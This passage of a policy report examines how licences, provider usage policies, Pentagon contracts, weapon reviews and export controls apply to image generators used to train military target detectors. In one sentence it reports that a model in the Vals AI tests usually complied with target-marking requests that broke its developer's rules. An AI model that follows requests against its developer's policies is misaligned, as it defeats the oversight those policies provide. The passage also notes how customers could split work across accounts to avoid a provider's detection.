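The Qwen editing model that did best in the TNO camouflage tests would therefore remain available to any army, and its successors probably would too. Even with automatic licensing, Beijing receives an application before each restricted model is released, and the ministry could later end automatic approval. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that the authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

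## Licences, provider policies and rules for military users

Export rules barely restrict an image generator that anyone can download, but its developer can still set conditions on its use. A licence covers people who run the model on their own computers, and a usage policy applies mainly to customers of the developer's online service. A government can also set rules for its own armed forces, whichever model they use.

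### Licences on open weights

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* bars the use of FLUX models for "military purposes" or surveillance, and extends the surveillance ban to research and development. The restrictions cover fine-tuned versions and "any data produced by the FLUX Model", which would include images generated for training. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, for the generator in TNO's vehicle experiment, has the same clause. TNO did not necessarily break it, because anyone can ask the company for a separate licence for a forbidden use, and a research institute may have its own terms.

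The licence binds anyone who downloads or uses the model and forbids them to help others break its terms. Someone who made FLUX images to train an army's detector would clearly be in breach. Someone who found the same images on the web would probably not be, because they never accepted the licence, and Black Forest Labs claims no ownership of the images that would let it object. The status of the finished detector is also unclear, because the only clause about training other models on FLUX images forbids models that compete with FLUX, and a tank detector does not compete with it.

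Other image models carry no such ban. Alibaba released Qwen-Image and its first editing version under the Apache License 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software for any purpose. Users mainly have to keep the copyright notices and mark their changes. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, rejects licences that exclude a field of use, so a licence that bans military use cannot meet that definition. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026) lists the FLUX.2 [dev] licence as not approved by the initiative.

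An army that obeyed the FLUX licence might not be at a disadvantage, because the permissively licensed Qwen model worked better than FLUX in the camouflage experiment.

Black Forest Labs can see little of what its users do. Visitors to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, must log in, give contact details and accept the licence before downloading the weights. But Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]* page offers the same weights under the same terms without that step. Unsloth makes software for training and running models, and republishing weights is ordinary practice. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* code page also offers compressed versions that run on consumer graphics cards, so users needn't rent computers from a cloud company that might notice how they use the model.

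Paying customers are subject to more oversight. Under Black Forest Labs' *FLUX [dev] Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025), they must report figures such as the number of images they generate, install tracking software if the company asks, and delete the model when the licence ends. The number of images still doesn't show whether they depict weapons. Services that run FLUX for other people are better placed to see the images. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* extend the ban to the service's own users and explicitly add weapons.

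If Black Forest Labs did discover a military user, it could end the licence and perhaps sue under Delaware law. The ban therefore has the most effect on users who were already the most cautious. The threat could worry a European defence contractor with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it would hardly worry a foreign army, and an armed group would probably never have read the terms.

### Usage policies for hosted models

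A provider that runs a model on its own computers receives every prompt and uploaded picture, and it can refuse a request or close an account. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), revised in August, forbids customers to use its models or their output for any "military, surveillance or law enforcement purpose". The policy has no separate rule on training data, but its ban on military use of output covers images made to train a military detector.

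Such a set is easier to ban than to recognise. A request for an armoured vehicle in snow could come from a game studio, and many of the images a detector needs show only fog, mud or birch forest, with no vehicle. A pattern across many requests might reveal more, such as 150 pictures each of 15 vehicles from every side, with reference photographs attached, but a careful customer could split the work between accounts or providers.

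A written rule also works only if the model follows it. Anthropic told reporters that the target-marking requests in the Vals AI tests broke its rules, yet its newest model in those tests usually complied with the requests. Language model providers have a further problem when a customer is powerful enough to reject the rules.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and Google

In 2026 the Pentagon began to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon retaliated by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the designation (Urwin, 2026, *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With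 the Pentagon*).

In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

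Google, by contrast, agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) adds that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) reports that Google cannot veto particular uses. The contract is secret, so these accounts rely on people who described it to journalists.

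In 2018, protest inside Google led the company to give up its contract for Project Maven (Fortune, 2026). This time, management went ahead even though nearly 600 employees signed an open letter. Google still turns down some work. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. A company can more easily refuse to build a specific weapon than control what a customer does with a general model.

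A clause that permits any lawful purpose would also permit generating training images for a target detector, even if it does not mention training data, since no American law forbids this.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) goes further than the contracts. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The military reason is clear, since a unit under fire can't have a supplier switch off its software over a disagreement about terms. But suppliers need the power to switch a model off to enforce their usage policies. Black Forest Labs' paid terms, which let the company order a customer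 to delete a model, would also be hard to reconcile with the memorandum.

Usage policies therefore work best against customers who depend on the provider and have little leverage over it, such as a small armed group that uses a hosted model to label drone footage. If the provider notices and closes the account, the group has to switch to open models, which may be weaker and which it must run itself.

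### Reviews and testing by armed forces

Rules for armed forces apply even if an engineer downloaded the generator anonymously. The main international rule is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The article prescribes no method and does not require the state to publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules.

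A reviewer has to judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians in the places where troops will use it. If the weapon relies on a detector, the answer depends on the detector's error rates, and rates measured on simulated images can mislead. Tests on the simulated road junction in Eindhoven would have hidden how badly rain at night affects a detector, and a lawyer reading the test report would have had no way to notice.

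American policy is more specific. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. A score on photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles would not meet that standard, given how badly camouflage hurt the performance of TNO's detector. The directive also requires data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. It doesn't distinguish real data from synthetic in this clause, but an auditor could hardly audit the data without knowing which were synthetic.

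Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human input, before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded, with exceptions for some defensive systems. If its algorithms or intended targets later change enough to fall outside the original approval, the process starts again. Using generated images to train the detector to recognise a new vehicle could be such a change, but the department decides whether a change is large enough to require new approval.

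The directive leaves out much military perception because it doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. It doesn't cover a detector on a reconnaissance drone, even if an artillery crew fires at whatever the detector finds. It does cover a drone that steers itself onto a target its operator has picked, but such a drone needs no senior approval. Of the Ukrainian systems described by the country's defence ministry, only the one that searches an area and chooses its own target would need that approval under the American rules.

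These rules may change, because the White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to warn of the risks of a rapid rewrite and to ask how the department would protect troops if a new version shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

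Congress has been moving the other way. An enacted provision adds legal reviews to the rules on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a later defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress. Testing rules set in law would be harder to rewrite in 90 days than those in a directive.

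### Records of synthetic data

In October 2024 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research held a seminar on how to govern synthetic data. Mantellassi's report on the seminar lists proposals from civilian debates, under which developers would label synthetic data, document how they made it, and name who is responsible for it. Technical bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers have begun work on standards, and a format called Croissant already attaches machine-readable descriptions to training datasets.

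Mantellassi points out that synthetic data adds people to the chain of responsibility. If a contractor's synthetic images cause a detector to make a mistake, the army may not be able to explain why the detector learned what it did. Open generators make the chain longer. The European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev], so an auditor could trace an image back to the generator but not to the data the generator was trained on.

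The share of training images that are synthetic is the simplest figure to record, but it is a poor guide to how well a detector performs. In TNO's vehicle experiment, a detector trained only on 24 real photographs per vehicle scored 83.1. Adding 300 synthetic images per vehicle, half from FLUX and half rendered from 3D models, made the training set 93% synthetic and raised the score to 88.4. With only eight real photographs per vehicle, the same addition made the set 97% synthetic, and the detector scored 79.1. A rule capping the synthetic share at half would have forbidden the detector that scored 88.4, the best of the three.

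A reviewer would learn more from a list of how many real photographs the team had of each kind of vehicle, and which sides and conditions they show. For the vehicle photographed only at a parade, the list would show that every generated image of its roof was a guess. The list should also cover civilian objects, since a detector trained on too few pictures of ambulances may classify them as trucks.

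Mantellassi also reports doubts about strict guidelines. The field may be too young to have settled good practice, and the same dataset could be responsible to use in one setting and irresponsible in another. These doubts apply to rules on how to make synthetic data, but much less to a rule that the final test must use real images, because that rule doesn't depend on how the training images were made.

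Such a test needs many pictures. To be 95% confident that a detector mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 buses for armoured carriers, a tester needs about 300 pictures of buses with no mistakes, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Neighbouring frames of one video don't count as separate pictures. The tester would need another 300 for night and more for each infrared camera. But buses are easy to photograph, even when nobody has photographed the adversary's new carrier, so a shortage of pictures is a poor reason to skip this part of the test, which protects civilians.

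These rules are limited because each state writes and enforces its own. A state at war may waive them, outsiders rarely see the results, and armed groups follow none of them.

### Controlling the models or the scarcer inputs

A government that wants to slow the spread of target recognition could instead limit access to the resources used to build it. It could restrict general-purpose image models, or rarer and more plainly military resources such as signature libraries, which hold measurements of how particular equipment looks to radar or infrared sensors.

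| What to control | Who holds it | Possible substitute | Cost to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open image generator | Anyone with a copy | Another generator, or rendering | High |
| Signature library | Armed forces and contractors | Simulation from a 3D model | Low |
| Labelled combat footage | Ukraine, Russia, some companies | Raw footage labelled with a general-purpose model | Low |
| Trained detector | Armies and their suppliers | A new detector, given the data | Low |

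The argument for controlling the models is that few companies can build them, so one decision before release affects every later user, whereas thousands of people may hold pictures of tanks. But capable generators have already been released, and no one can recall them. Their military contribution is also modest. In TNO's vehicle experiment, a team with eight photographs of each vehicle would have gained much more from sixteen extra photographs than from FLUX. Restricting generators would burden film studios and advertisers for a small military effect.

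Supporters of model controls can answer that the next release may matter more than the last. Generators sometimes differ widely. Qwen's edits helped against camouflage, for example, while Flux.2's did no better than black bars. On radar images of aircraft, the newer generators helped a classifier and the oldest one hurt it. These differences are a good reason to test each new model on recognition tasks before release, but a weaker reason to restrict image models as a class, because Adamkiewicz and colleagues found newer models worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5 at producing training images from names alone. Beijing and the Western governments would also have to agree on any restriction, since the strongest open models come from both sides.

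The scarcer inputs affect a detector's performance more, and civilian businesses don't need inputs such as a library of howitzer signatures. The owners of these inputs already want to keep them secret. Ukraine, for example, keeps its frames inside a secure platform, so it can see who uses them and cut off access.

But the scarcer inputs also have substitutes. Scalian trained a good radar classifier on simulated images of 3D models found on the internet. General-purpose models can propose labels for raw video, which worries Vals AI, and then only the video is scarce. Trained detectors can also be captured when the drones carrying them crash behind enemy lines, and whoever recovers one may be able to work out which camouflage defeats it.

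Most of these substitutes work well for well-documented equipment. 3D models of a T-72 are easy to find online, but there may be none of a vehicle that an army has shown once at a parade, and a generator makes up any side of a vehicle that its source images do not show. Controls on signatures and footage are therefore most effective for the newest equipment, whose signatures and footage would help an adversary most. They are probably not worth the trouble for old Soviet tanks.

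Keeping real images secret denies them to adversaries who could train detectors on them, but also to independent testers who need them. Liezenga and colleagues could show how badly civilian detectors do on military footage only because they had access to the closed STORE collection. If every army locks its footage away, armies without their own will train and test on synthetic images, and more of them will field detectors that fail on real streets. The Ukrainian arrangement suggests that an owner of footage could score outsiders' detectors without showing them any of it, although the outsiders would have to trust the owner not to keep the detectors.

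Mantellassi asks whether control lists should cover some synthetic datasets, since a market in them could supply people who would misuse them. Listing all of them would make little sense. Generated images can't reveal more about a vehicle than the information used to make them, so a set built from web photographs gives a buyer little that is secret, while one rendered from a classified 3D model or a measured radar signature could reveal the original. Licensing officers would need to know what each dataset was made from, and they could learn that only from the maker's records.
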